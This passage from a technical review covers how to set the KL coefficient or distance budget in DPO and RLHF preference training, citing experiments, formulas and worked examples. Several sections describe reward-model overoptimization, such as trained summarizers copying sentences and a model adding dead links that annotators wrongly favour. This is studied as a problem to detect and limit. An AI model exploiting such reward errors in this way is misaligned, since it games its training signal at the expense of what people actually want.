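No published work appears to have tested this procedure, or SafeBayes itself, on preference training for language models. DPO produces a single policy rather than a posterior over policies, so the score resembles the version of SafeBayes that uses average parameters.

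The simple procedure favors high values of β, because a higher β makes DPO learn faster at first. In the one-pair model of a short run, the implicit reward gap reaches 0.05 at β = 0.01, 2.2 at β = 0.1 and 6.9 at β = 1. On a new batch of similar pairs with the same labels, the losses would be 0.67, 0.11 and 0.001. The highest β would have the lowest loss whether or not it gave the best policy. To remove this advantage, the developer could divide the data into ten blocks and, before scoring each block, retrain to convergence on all the earlier ones. For each value of β, even a single pass over the earlier blocks each time would take 4.5 times as much training as one pass through the whole dataset.

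With plenty of data and full convergence, all values of β get the same score, because the policy can offset a doubled β by halving its margins, which leaves its predictions of the labels unchanged. Any difference between the scores therefore reflects how a particular model learns from limited data, and there is no reason to expect the winning value to equal β₀/ρ.

A separate reward model avoids both difficulties. The team could run SafeBayes on its last layer alone, which takes little compute because the language model's features stay fixed. They could then train the policy on the rewards averaged over the posterior, with the coefficient β₀.

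### Predicting labels and producing good outputs

All of these methods choose the settings that best describe the labels on pairs the developer has already collected. Neither predicting labels well nor estimating more accurately what people want guarantees that a DPO model will write better answers.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, trained between 16 and 29 versions of a language model for each task, each specializing in one aspect of quality. They merged these versions to suit individual users simulated by other language models. They used a Bayesian method to infer the merge weights from each user's choices between pairs of outputs. With up to 100 choices, these weights varied less across samples of choices than weights estimated by maximum likelihood, which uses no prior.

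The simulated users nevertheless tended to prefer the outputs from maximum likelihood. With 100 choices, the Bayesian version won 28% of decided comparisons on radiology summaries, 45% on image captions and 43% on stories. With 500 choices, it won 44% to 46%. A possible reason is that the prior pulled the weights towards an equal mixture, which the users liked much less than a personalized one. The result shows that a more stable estimate can produce a less popular model, but it doesn't test empirical Bayes, because Shen and colleagues fixed the scale of the prior before collecting any choices.

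The reliability may also be lower for responses the trained policy writes than for those in the dataset. If the squared standard error rises from 0.8 to 2.4 and the gold variance stays at 1.2, ρ falls from 0.6 to 0.33 and the coefficient should be 3 β₀ instead of 1.67 β₀. A Laplace approximation can detect some of this increase in error, but only if the reward model's features distinguish the new responses from familiar ones. β also affects how far the policy moves, so the developer would have to repeat the estimate during training.

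### Why the labels can't determine β₀

Even perfect labels contain no information about the base coefficient β₀. The probability that an annotator chooses y₁ over y₂ depends on the two rewards, the annotator's consistency and the chance of a mistake, but not on how much the developer values staying near the reference policy. The marginal likelihood is therefore the same for every β₀, and no number of labels would change a Bayesian's belief about it.

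β₀ is a rate of exchange. It is the amount of gold reward that the developer would give up to keep the policy one nat closer to the reference policy. Suppose one company is adapting a medical assistant whose reference policy has passed months of testing, and another is building a tool for writing stories. The first might choose β₀ = 1 and the second β₀ = 0.1. If they had identical labels with a reliability of 0.6, the rule would give coefficients of 1.67 and 0.17, and nothing in the labels could show that either company was wrong.

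DPO's formula for the probability of a label contains β, but the policy can offset any change in β by changing its margins. Estimating β₀ would take a different kind of data, such as tests of abilities that the reference policy has but the comparisons don't cover. The developer would still have to decide how much each ability is worth.

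## Fixing a distance budget instead of a coefficient

A developer who can't decide how much reward should justify each nat of KL divergence can instead set a KL budget, K, that limits the total number of nats. Rescaling the reward model's scores doesn't change the policy a budget gives, but it does change the effect of a given β. In OpenAI's overoptimization experiment, gold reward depended only on the distance a policy had reached, which a budget sets directly. But the right budget still depends on the reliability ρ, and a fixed budget doesn't make the policy move less when labels are noisy, as a fixed β does.

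### Trading a penalty for a limit

With a budget, training looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] subject to KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ K

Let V(K) be the highest average reward a policy can reach within K nats of the reference policy. V rises with K, but each further nat adds less than the one before. With a penalty of β per nat, the optimal policy is at the distance where a further nat would add only β to the reward. A budget of K therefore gives the same policy as a coefficient equal to the slope of V at K.

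In the three-response example, a budget of 0.32 nats matches β = 1 and a budget of 0.02 nats matches β = 4. A policy that always answers C is log(1/0.20) = 1.61 nats from the reference policy, so any budget above that has no effect and matches β = 0. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) proves the same correspondence between budget and coefficient for a related problem that limits divergence from a target distribution.

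If rewards are normally distributed, the conversion between β and K is simple. As in the earlier calculation, a coefficient of β raises the average proxy reward by s²/β, where s is the standard deviation of the proxy rewards of the reference policy's responses to a prompt. The KL divergence is the square of that increase divided by 2s²:

KL = (s²/β)² / (2s²) = s²/(2β²), or equivalently β = s/√(2K)

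| Standard deviation of rewards, s | KL divergence at a fixed β of 0.25 | β that matches a fixed budget of 8 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 nats | 0.125 |
| 1 | 8 nats | 0.25 |
| 2 | 32 nats | 0.5 |

A developer who fixes β at 0.25 without knowing the scale of the rewards could end up anywhere from 2 to 32 nats from the reference policy. With a fixed budget, the policy is the same in every row. It would stay the same even if the rewards weren't normally distributed, because doubling every reward never changes which policy within K nats has the highest average reward.

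Standardizing the rewards only partly solves the problem. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* rescales the reward model's scores to a variance of 1 across all prompts and responses, but only differences between responses to the same prompt affect the policy. If half of the variance comes from differences between prompts, the variance within a prompt, s², is 0.5, and β = 0.25 gives a KL divergence of 4 nats instead of 8.

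A budget usually applies to the average over prompts, so the policy can move further on some prompts than on others. Suppose half of the prompts have s = 1 and half have s = 2. A budget of 8 nats then corresponds to a single β of 0.40, which moves the policy 3.2 nats on the first group and 12.8 nats on the second. If the rewards in the second group vary more only because annotators guessed, the policy moves furthest on the prompts with the least reliable labels.

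### How the budget depends on reliability

The rule β₀/ρ converts into a rule for the budget. If s_gold is the standard deviation of the gold rewards, independent errors raise the variance of the proxy rewards to s² = s_gold²/ρ. Substituting this and β = β₀/ρ into the conversion gives

K = (s_gold²/ρ) · ρ²/(2β₀²) = ρ · K₀, where K₀ = s_gold²/(2β₀²)

The best budget is K₀ multiplied by the reliability ρ, where K₀ is the best budget for a perfectly accurate reward. A team that would accept 10 nats with perfect rewards should accept 6 nats when ρ = 0.6.

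The annotators' consistency κ drops out of this formula because it shrinks the proxy rewards and the matching β by the same factor, so a developer who sets a budget doesn't need to know κ. The full rule for a coefficient, β₀ · κ/ρ, requires κ, which the developer can't determine from the comparisons alone.

A developer who ignores unreliability can lose most of the benefit of training. If the right budget is K*, spending a budget of K gives a net gain (expected gold reward minus β₀ times the KL divergence) of β₀ · (2√(K · K*) − K). When ρ = 0.5, K₀ is twice the right budget, and using it loses 17% of the best possible net gain. When ρ = 0.25, using K₀ loses the entire gain.

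With a fixed coefficient, noisy labels tend to move the policy less, and a budget removes this useful side effect. Suppose every label is a coin toss, and the reward model fits random scores with a standard deviation of 0.1. At β = 0.25, the policy moves only 0.08 nats. With a budget of 8 nats, training would lower β to 0.025 and move the policy the full 8 nats in a meaningless direction. A fixed budget therefore needs an estimate of ρ more than a fixed coefficient does.

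### Adjusting β to hold a target

The team behind *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. For some experiments they therefore adjusted β during training to reach a chosen target K:

error = (current KL − K)/K, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · error)

If the target is 8 nats and the policy is at 8.8, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At 12 nats the error would be 0.5, but the limit reduces it to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. Doubling β takes at least 35 updates and raising it tenfold takes at least 117, so a poor starting value matters in a short run.

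"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" used a target KL divergence of 6 nats for making text more descriptive and 10 nats for making it more positive. The model wrote 24 tokens per response, so these targets allow an average of about 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token. With the same target, a response ten times as long would have a tenth as many nats per token, so a developer can't copy a target from a project with responses of a different length.

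A policy can reach the target KL divergence and still earn less reward than is possible at that distance. In a test with a known reward, the researchers estimated the best reward available at each KL divergence. After training on 2 million samples, their policies scored well below that estimate, though longer training closed most of the gap.

Slow adjustment can also let the policy overshoot. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a run in which an adaptive controller started β at 0.05. The policy moved far from the reference policy, the penalty grew until it outweighed the reward, and the reward began to fall midway through training.

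The controller also depends on an estimate of the KL divergence, usually the average log-ratio over a batch of sampled responses. Developers often clip extreme log-ratios to keep this average stable. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) shows that clipping reduces sampling noise but adds an error that more samples don't remove.

For example, the earlier policy that gives a one-in-a-million response 1% of the time has a KL divergence of 0.08 nats, but clipping log-ratios at 5 would halve the estimate. A batch of 64 responses also has a 53% chance of not including the rare response. The estimate is then slightly negative, and the controller lowers β.

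DPO has no separate KL term for a controller to adjust, but a developer can sample responses from the model at intervals during training, measure the KL divergence, and stop training when it reaches K.

### How the budget should grow with the data

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias ask how the budget should depend on the number of comparisons, n. In their model, every possible response has an independent gold reward from a normal distribution with standard deviation s_gold. A random share f of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. They prove that no policy within K nats of the reference policy can raise the average gold reward by more than

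s_gold · √( 2 · min(K, log(1 + 2fn)) )

The formula combines two limits. Moving K nats is roughly as selective as picking the best of e^K responses, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average, so the gain is limited to about √(2K) standard deviations. The second limit comes from the n comparisons, which cover at most 2n responses, of which about 2fn are relevant to a given prompt. Even someone who knew exactly how good all of those were could only pick the best of 2fn, so once K passes log(2fn), the labels cannot guide further movement.

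Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and proxies that come close to this limit, with log(f√(2n)) in place of log(1 + 2fn). They conclude that K should grow like log(fn). A smaller budget misses possible improvements, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

The advice is more precise about how the budget should grow with the dataset than about how large it should be. Going from 50,000 to 100,000 comparisons adds log 2, or about 0.7 nats, whatever f is. For the team's 50,000 comparisons, the two bounds give 5.8 and 11.5 nats if every response is relevant to every prompt, and 3.5 and 9.2 nats if one in ten is. Nobody knows f for a real dataset. It represents how well labels on one prompt help with another, which for a real reward model depends on what it learns from the text.

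The theorem also doesn't imply that a larger budget would do harm. The proxy in the construction is the expected gold reward given the labels, so its errors are already shrunk towards the average, and the guaranteed gain stays level when K exceeds the limit. An ordinary reward model has no such guarantee, and a larger budget for optimizing against it can lower the gold reward.

To test the law, they took gold rewards from Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 300,000 pairs. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs. They then found the highest gold reward each proxy could produce on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses per prompt, using both best-of-N sampling and reweighting the responses by exp(r/β).

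The highest gold reward grew in line with √(log n), where n is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy under best-of-N, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log n, 80.3% for √n and 57.1% for n. The √(log n) and log n curves are hard to tell apart because log n only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, though tests on the two larger proxies favoured √(log n).

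These results support the prediction about reward, but only indirectly support the advice about K. The researchers fitted the height of the peak, not the KL divergence at which it occurred. They also didn't train any policies, so the same budget may not carry over to reinforcement learning, which uses more nats of KL divergence than best-of-N.

### What noisy labels change

In a second set of runs, Aouad and colleagues drew each label at random from the Bradley–Terry model instead of always choosing the response with the higher gold reward. This changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The square-root curve still explained 94.7% to 96.3% of the variation for the two smaller proxies, though log n fit slightly better for the smallest.

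The theorem's upper limit is the same with and without noise. Noise lowers the gain that the construction guarantees at a given n, but with enough comparisons the guarantee approaches the noise-free one because the random errors average out. Each response in the construction appears in many comparisons, whereas each of the team's responses appears in only one.

The proof's guarantee also becomes useful only with far more comparisons than any real dataset contains. Suppose the noise scale in the Bradley–Terry model equals the standard deviation of the gold rewards. With 50,000 comparisons, the proof's bound still lets noise reduce the gold reward by more than 20,000 standard deviations, which guarantees almost nothing. The evidence that the law holds under noise therefore comes from the experiments, which covered random choices by a single judge but not errors that annotators share.

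The scaling law seems to conflict with the rule K = ρ · K₀, under which a reliability of 0.5 halves the budget. If random flips mainly reduce the effective number of labels, by the factor (1 − 2ε)² from the earlier analyses, then a flip rate of 0.16 lowers log n by only 0.8 nats. The two differ because the scaling law has no penalty for distance, while β₀ adds one. A developer who accepts both simplified models should use the smaller of the two budgets, since moving further than either one allows does more harm than good.

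For example, if the team's K₀ is 10 nats, ρ is 0.6 and the labels can support 8 nats, the budget should be 6 nats. If doubling the data halves the error variance, ρ rises to 0.75 and the budget to 7.5 nats, still below what the labels can support.

### Limits on each update

Many reinforcement learning methods use a trust region, but it usually limits each update, not the total distance. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) limits the KL divergence between the policy before and after an update. PPO replaces this with a simpler rule that removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than about 20% in one update.

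*LoGRA* (2026) sets an explicit KL budget for each update. It predicts the divergence that a proposed update would cause and rescales the update to match the budget. Because the divergence grows with the square of the update's size, an update that would use four times the budget is halved.

KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the size of a small policy change, so small steps in the same direction add up quickly. If 100 updates of 0.001 nats each all push in the same direction, the total is 100² × 0.001 = 10 nats. If their directions are unrelated, the total is about 0.1 nats. A limit on each update therefore keeps training stable but does not determine how far the policy will end up from the reference policy. A consistent bias in the reward pushes in the same direction every time, so it uses up the distance budget much faster than random errors do.

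Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ETR*, let the limit vary with the strength of the training signal. They start from GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each response against others to the same prompt. For each response, the largest useful change in probability is

0.2 + 0.1 · tanh(A) + 0.1 · 4q(1 − q)

Here A is the advantage, meaning how much better the response scored than the others, and q is the share of responses to that prompt that were correct. If four of eight responses are correct, A is 1 for the correct ones and −1 for the wrong ones, and the limits are 0.38 and 0.22. According to a derivation in the paper, the limit should grow with the square root of the signal's strength, but the method uses this simpler sum.

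On four mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 47.1% with the fixed limit of 0.2, 48.7% with a fixed limit of 0.28 and 51.5% with the varying limit. Qwen2.5-7B-Math averaged 33.8%, 41.2% and 42.4%, so most of its improvement came from loosening the limit rather than varying it.

A program checked the answers in these experiments, so a high score meant a correct response. With a learned reward, a very high proxy score partly reflects error in the response's favor, so the method would allow the largest updates on the responses most likely to be overrated. The other term has a similar problem, because a success rate near 50% is informative in mathematics, but a 50% preference rate may only mean that annotators were guessing.

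### Moving the reference policy

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, update the reference policy itself during training. They call the approach TR-DPO, for "trust region", and apply it to IPO and to KTO, a loss that weighs losses more heavily than equal gains. There are two versions:

- A soft update follows every training step. It sets the reference policy's weights to α times the trained model's weights plus 1 − α times the reference policy's old weights.
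- A hard update copies the trained model into the reference policy at fixed intervals, such as every 512 steps.

Moving the reference policy is meant to reduce overoptimization. In ordinary DPO, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses often both fall, and responses outside the data become more likely. The loss flattens out as the margin grows, which Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest makes the fall hard to reverse. Moving the reference policy brings the margin back towards zero, where the loss still has curvature. In the small test where ordinary DPO had moved probability to sequences outside the data, the method made those sequences less likely.

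The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length, for two 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. The results for the fixed reference policy come from an earlier paper that used the same setup.

| Starting model and loss | Fixed reference policy | Soft updates | Hard updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, DPO | 18.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| Base, IPO | 14.4% | 29.5% | 28.1% |
| Base, KTO | 14.2% | 14.7% | 16.5% |
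| Instruct, DPO | 40.3% | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Instruct, IPO | 35.6% | 43.6% | 42.6% |
| Instruct, KTO | 33.1% | 37.9% | 41.3% |

Results on summaries of Reddit posts were less uniform. Across three sizes of Pythia model and three loss functions, hard updates won more comparisons than they lost in eight of nine combinations, but soft updates did so in only four.

The main objection is that nothing limits the total distance from the original model. In the Bayesian reading, each hard update turns the posterior into the new prior, and training then applies the same labels to it again. If every round runs to convergence, m rounds at a coefficient of β give

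π_ref · exp(r/β) · … · exp(r/β) = π_ref · exp(m · r/β)

up to a constant. This is the policy that a single round would give at β/m. In the three-response example, four rounds at β = 4 end at the same policy as one round at β = 1. With enough rounds, the effective coefficient approaches zero. Using new labels in each round would be ordinary Bayesian updating, but reusing old ones counts the same evidence repeatedly.

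Soft updates loosen the limit even faster. With α = 0.6 and steady training, the reference policy is never more than about 1.7 steps behind the trained model. The margin stays close to zero, so even a label the model has already learned keeps updating it at almost full strength.

Gorbatovski and colleagues acknowledge that they relax the limit on distance, and argue that moving away from the original model is fine if quality improves. On Anthropic's dialogue data, their models reached higher KL divergences than ordinary DPO and scored better than DPO at the same divergence. GPT-4 judged quality on 150 provocative prompts.

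Lee and colleagues tested TR-DPO against their own ε-DPO with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. TR-DPO moved further from the reference policy than either DPO or ε-DPO, and did worse than ε-DPO at the same distance. This doesn't contradict the earlier comparison, which was with ordinary DPO. Both comparisons used another model as the judge, so the results provide little evidence about errors that such judges share with the labels.

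A developer could still use a moving reference policy and keep a copy of the original model to measure total distance. Training would stop when the KL divergence from that copy reached K.

### Limiting the reward instead

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) limits the proxy reward instead of the distance. The paper uses the term "proxy point" for the proxy reward at which gold reward peaks. Its most successful method tries to keep the policy's average proxy reward at that point while staying as close as possible to the reference policy.

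With a single reward, setting a target for the average proxy reward gives the same family of policies as setting a KL budget. If the proxy reward is normally distributed with standard deviation s under the reference policy, raising its average by θ requires θ²/(2s²) nats, so a target increase of 4 with s = 1 means a budget of 8 nats. A target is more useful when training combines several rewards that become unreliable at different points. Each reward then has its own weight, which rises while the reward is below its target and falls while it is above.

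They tested this on GPT-2 with two rewards for continuing a conversation. One measured overlap with the wording of a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other text-quality measures in place of gold reward. Two of the constrained methods did better than PPO with a KL penalty. Setting both targets 10% too low made quality level off sooner, and setting them 10% too high lowered quality.

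The best targets also depended on how the two rewards interacted. Targets chosen for each reward separately did worse than targets chosen for both together.

Finding these targets took ten training runs scored with the gold measure, or one longer run that checked it repeatedly. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that all their methods need some access to the gold measure. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses the method as a baseline with one learned reward model, and also finds the proxy point by checking against a gold model. Without gold rewards, the team can't set a target this way.

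### Errors that fit inside the budget

A budget limits how far the policy moves, but not in which direction. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that training within a smaller KL limit still optimizes the same flawed reward. It recommends correcting the reward instead, and notes that some recent reasoning projects drop the KL penalty. At least one of those projects used rewards computed from fixed rules, so there may have been less reason to distrust a high score.

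When errors are heavy-tailed, even a small budget allows extreme mistakes. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million response with a mistaken proxy reward of 1,000, a budget of 8 nats would let the policy give that response 63% of the time.

The guarantees for ordinary errors are also weak, because they allow the reward model's typical error to grow by a factor of √C, where C is the coverage coefficient. For normally distributed rewards and a budget of K nats, C = e^(2K), so the factor is e^K, which is 2.7 at 1 nat and about 3,000 at 8 nats. Actual errors may be much smaller, but a budget of 8 nats doesn't guarantee that.

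When annotators share an error, the best budget can be zero. In the three-response example with dead links, even a move of 0.02 nats made the model worse.

The summarization models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* learned to copy whole sentences, which made the summaries accurate but was not what the researchers wanted. Labelers preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. The researchers suspect that some labelers checked for copying because it was quick.

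The original model opened about 10% of its news summaries with the first three words of the article, and the trained model did so in 78%. That increase can occur with a KL divergence of only 1.2 nats, because the original model already copied sometimes. A budget small enough to prevent the increase would also prevent most useful changes.

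## Comparing candidate settings without ground truth

A developer who can't calculate the right β can train several models with different values and ask annotators which one writes better. Annotators who make mistakes can still rank the models correctly if their mistakes don't depend on which model wrote a response. But if training has exploited a bias that annotators share, they will tend to prefer the overoptimized model, and the developer needs other checks to detect the overoptimization.

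The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose settings that range from very close to the reference policy to further away than seems wise.
2. Produce a model for each setting and measure its KL divergence from the reference policy.
3. Have annotators compare neighbouring models on new prompts, in random order and without knowing which model wrote which response.
4. Start with the most cautious model and move outwards. Stop when the next model no longer wins, or wins only because of something like length.

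### Published values

Developers often start from values others have published. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for part of an open-source training library, gives a default β of 0.1 and a default flip rate of zero. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, lists β = 5 for all three DPO runs. Its developers varied the learning rate and the number of comparisons but kept β fixed. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) and *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reused Olmo 3's settings. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) describes a search over β = 5 and β = 10 with three learning rates. These teams chose β by searching or by copying earlier recipes, not by estimating how reliable their labels were.

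The same β can set different regularization strengths in different losses, so its values can't always be compared directly. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that standard DPO adds up the log-ratios of all the tokens in a response, while the Olmo version divides that total by the response's length. A β of 5 in the Olmo version is therefore equivalent to 0.01 in standard DPO when both responses have 500 tokens, and to 0.1 when both have 50.

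The DPO and SimPO ranges in this table come from the searches in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026). The last row comes from an example in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*.

| Training method | Published β | What the number sets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 0.01 to 0.3 | The KL coefficient |
| DPO divided by length | 5 | The KL coefficient times the response length |
| IPO | 0.1 | A target margin of 5 nats |
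| SLiC's hinge loss | 0.1 | A target margin of 10 nats |
| SimPO | 0.3 to 3 | The scale of a reward that uses no reference policy |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | 0.001 | The KL coefficient, on that project's reward scale |

Even within one loss, a published value is only a starting point. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained Qwen3 models of five sizes using many combinations of β and learning rate. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best combination would beat the worst in about 84% of comparisons, and the worst combinations left the model worse than it was before DPO. The best settings also depended on the data. For the two largest models, the best settings on one preference dataset were the worst of the nine tried on another.

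The range of candidate settings should include some very cautious ones. Jinnai and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 25% of the reward model's training labels were noise and best-of-N sampling got worse beyond 16 samples, or only about 1.8 nats of KL divergence. If the best setting found is at either end of the range, the developer should extend the range before trusting that setting.

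### Producing candidates without retraining

Training a separate model for every β is expensive. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, approximate the other models by combining the reference policy with a single trained one. If π_β is the best policy at β, then the best policy at β/λ is

π_{β/λ}(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · (π_β(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))^λ

This follows from the formula for the best policy, because the ratio in brackets is proportional to exp(r/β), and raising it to the power λ gives exp(λr/β). Setting λ = 0 gives the reference policy, and λ = 1 gives the trained model. In the three-response example, applying λ = 4 to the model trained at β = 4 gives the same probabilities as training at β = 1.

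A language model can't apply this formula to every possible response, so the method applies it to one token at a time. At each step, both models give every possible next token a score, called a logit. The method draws the next token from

softmax( λ · logits of the trained model + (1 − λ) · logits of the reference policy )

This is exact for single-token responses, but usually not for longer ones. Suppose the reference policy starts half of its responses with X and half with Y. Responses that start with X have a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, and responses that start with Y always have a reward of 1. The best policy at β = 1 starts with X 61% of the time.

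| Target β | λ | Correct share starting with X | Share under the token-by-token method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 53% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 79% | 70% |

In this example, the error is larger when the developer extrapolates beyond the trained model than when they interpolate between the reference model and the trained model. The formula also assumes that the trained model has reached the best policy for its β. After a short training run it may be far from that policy, so the developer should identify each candidate by its measured KL divergence instead of by β/λ.

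Liu and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a model at β = 0.1 and used six values of λ to imitate coefficients from 0.2 down to 0.01. They also trained models at those coefficients and had PaLM 2 judge both sets on 1,000 posts. The win rates generally agreed, and the results for both sets suggested that a coefficient of 0.1 regularized too strongly. They also measured how often each model gave the human-preferred summary a higher average log-probability per token. On this measure, the two sets diverged as λ rose above 1.

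The method also helped with Zephyr-7B, a chat model trained with DPO at β = 0.1. The results suggested that β = 0.2 would do almost as well in conversation. A model retrained at 0.2 scored 7.23 out of 10, compared with 7.37 for the original, and kept more of its mathematical ability. At very high values of λ, such as 10, responses became incoherent.

Running two models doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest using the method to find promising values of β and then retraining only at those values.

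### Saved checkpoints

Checkpoints saved during a single run also provide candidates with little extra compute. In OpenAI's overoptimization experiment, a larger β had about the same effect on gold reward as stopping earlier. *GroupDPO* (2026) reports results that fit this pattern. The table shows the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on six mathematics benchmarks, at an earlier checkpoint and at step 1,139.

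| β | Earlier checkpoint | Step 1,139 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.6 (step 500) | 46.5 |
| 5 | 50.7 (step 600) | 47.2 |
| 10 | 51.2 (step 600) | 50.4 |
| 15 | 51.1 (step 1,100) | 49.6 |

At the earlier checkpoints, β made almost no difference. By step 1,139, the models with lower β had lost the most. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, since the two checkpoints at β = 15 differ by 1.5 points despite being only 39 steps apart.

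A developer can also drop weak settings before training finishes. Mahadik and colleagues ranked their settings after about 30% of training, and the correlation with the final ranking was between 0.85 and 0.90 for the three smallest models but only 0.63 for the largest. An early ranking can favour a high β because it makes DPO learn faster at first. The settings that all five models shared covered only a fourfold range of β, so this bias could be stronger in a wider search.

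### Ranking models with imperfect labels

Suppose people truly prefer model A's response to model B's in a share w of comparisons, and annotators reverse any preference with probability ε. Flips change this share just as they change the preference rate on a single pair, so A's observed win rate is

ε + (1 − 2ε) · w

The observed win rate rises with the true win rate whenever ε is below one half, and a true rate of 50% still appears as 50%. With enough comparisons, the annotators therefore rank the models correctly. If mistakes are equally likely on every pair, the team's upper limit for ε is 0.16, and at that value a true win rate of 60% appears as 56.8%.

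Flipped labels shrink the measured lead of the better setting, so detecting it takes more comparisons. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 60% at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 196 comparisons with perfect labels and 424 at a flip rate of ε = 0.16. If mistakes cluster on hard pairs and ε is 0.27, the developer needs about 930.

Mistakes that cluster on hard prompts can also change which model ranks higher. Suppose annotators judge the easy half of the prompts perfectly but reverse 40% of preferences on the hard half. If model A truly beats model B in 45% of comparisons on easy prompts and 60% on hard ones, its overall win rate is 52.5%. The annotators would report 45% and 52%, for an average of 48.5%, so model B would seem better. A developer should therefore also compare the models separately on each kind of prompt, especially if the annotators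 disagree more on some kinds than on others.

Comparing two candidates directly takes fewer labels than comparing each with the reference policy. Suppose the candidates beat the reference policy 60% and 65% of the time. At ε = 0.16, detecting that difference takes about 3,300 comparisons with the reference policy for each candidate. If the win rates follow the Bradley–Terry model, the better candidate beats the other 55.3% of the time, and about 1,500 direct comparisons are enough to detect the difference.

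Small differences between settings near the best one are hard to detect, but they also matter little. When annotators can't separate two neighbouring candidates, the developer should choose the one with stronger regularization, since optimizing too far usually does more harm than stopping early.

Choosing the winner from several noisy scores also makes it look better than it is. If five equally good models each have 500 comparisons against the same opponent, the top one will appear about 2.6 percentage points too good on average. Dong (2025), in *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training*, tried five values of β in a version of DPO that trains on only some tokens. Win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, were as follows:

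| β | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 18.6% | 22.5% | 21.8% | 19.7% | 17.9% |

Each figure has a standard error of nearly two points, so the test can't show whether 0.01 is better than 0.02. Dong also reports the winning 22.5% as a main result, which makes it slightly optimistic. A developer can avoid this bias by testing the winner again on prompts not used to choose it. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) describes a similar search over a setting that controls how much to trust numerical ratings. The best value had a win rate of 23.5% and the next best 19.6%, each with a standard error of about 1.4 points or more. A different value was best for another family of models.

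### Noisy validation sets

Developers often choose settings by their loss on held-out comparisons, which contain the same kinds of mistakes as the training data. Random label flips preserve the ranking of models by accuracy, for the same reason they preserve the ranking by win rate, but they can change the ranking by loss. Suppose one model always gives the truly preferred response a probability of 95%, while another gives it 80%. On clean labels, their losses are 0.05 and 0.22. If 16% of the labels are wrong, the losses become 0.52 and 0.45. The worse model now has the lower loss because it is less confident when a label is wrong.

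Validation loss can also fail for other reasons. When Mahadik and colleagues chose the settings with the lowest validation loss, the resulting models scored on average 62% of the way down from the best score to the worst on conversation benchmarks. For the smallest model, this method selected the worst setting. They didn't vary the amount of label noise, so their results don't show how much of the problem came from wrong labels. Training metrics are generally a poor guide to the quality of a DPO model's writing, so a developer should compare the models' responses.

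### When annotators prefer the worse model

Win rates become misleading when annotators' errors depend on which model wrote the response. Suppose an overoptimized model adds a dead link to its responses on 20% of prompts. The link makes those responses worse, so the model truly wins only 20% of those comparisons, but annotators would choose it every time if they made no random mistakes. On the other prompts, it is as good as its opponent. Its true win rate is therefore 44%, but without random mistakes annotators would prefer it 60% of the time. If random mistakes flip 16% of labels, its observed win rate is 56.8%, the same as for a model that truly wins 60% of comparisons and is affected only by random mistakes. Collecting more labels would not correct this error and would make the developer more confident in the wrong model.

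A second judge helps only if it has different biases. Mahadik and colleagues had two language models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, score the same responses. The judges' rankings of the settings had correlations of 0.90 to 0.98, except for the smallest model, where the correlation was −0.27. The high correlations make it unlikely that those rankings reflect only one judge's quirks, but the judges may share biases, as Mahadik and colleagues acknowledge.

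A developer can test for some biases directly. For length, they can fit the results of the comparisons to

P(A wins) = σ( a + b · log(length of A's response / length of B's response) )

σ(a) is A's estimated win rate when the two responses are equally long. If A wins 54% of comparisons, its responses are typically 35% longer, and b is 0.65, then its win rate at equal length is about 49%. This adjustment also removes any real benefit of fuller answers, so a developer who wants fuller answers should read some of the longer responses before rejecting the model.

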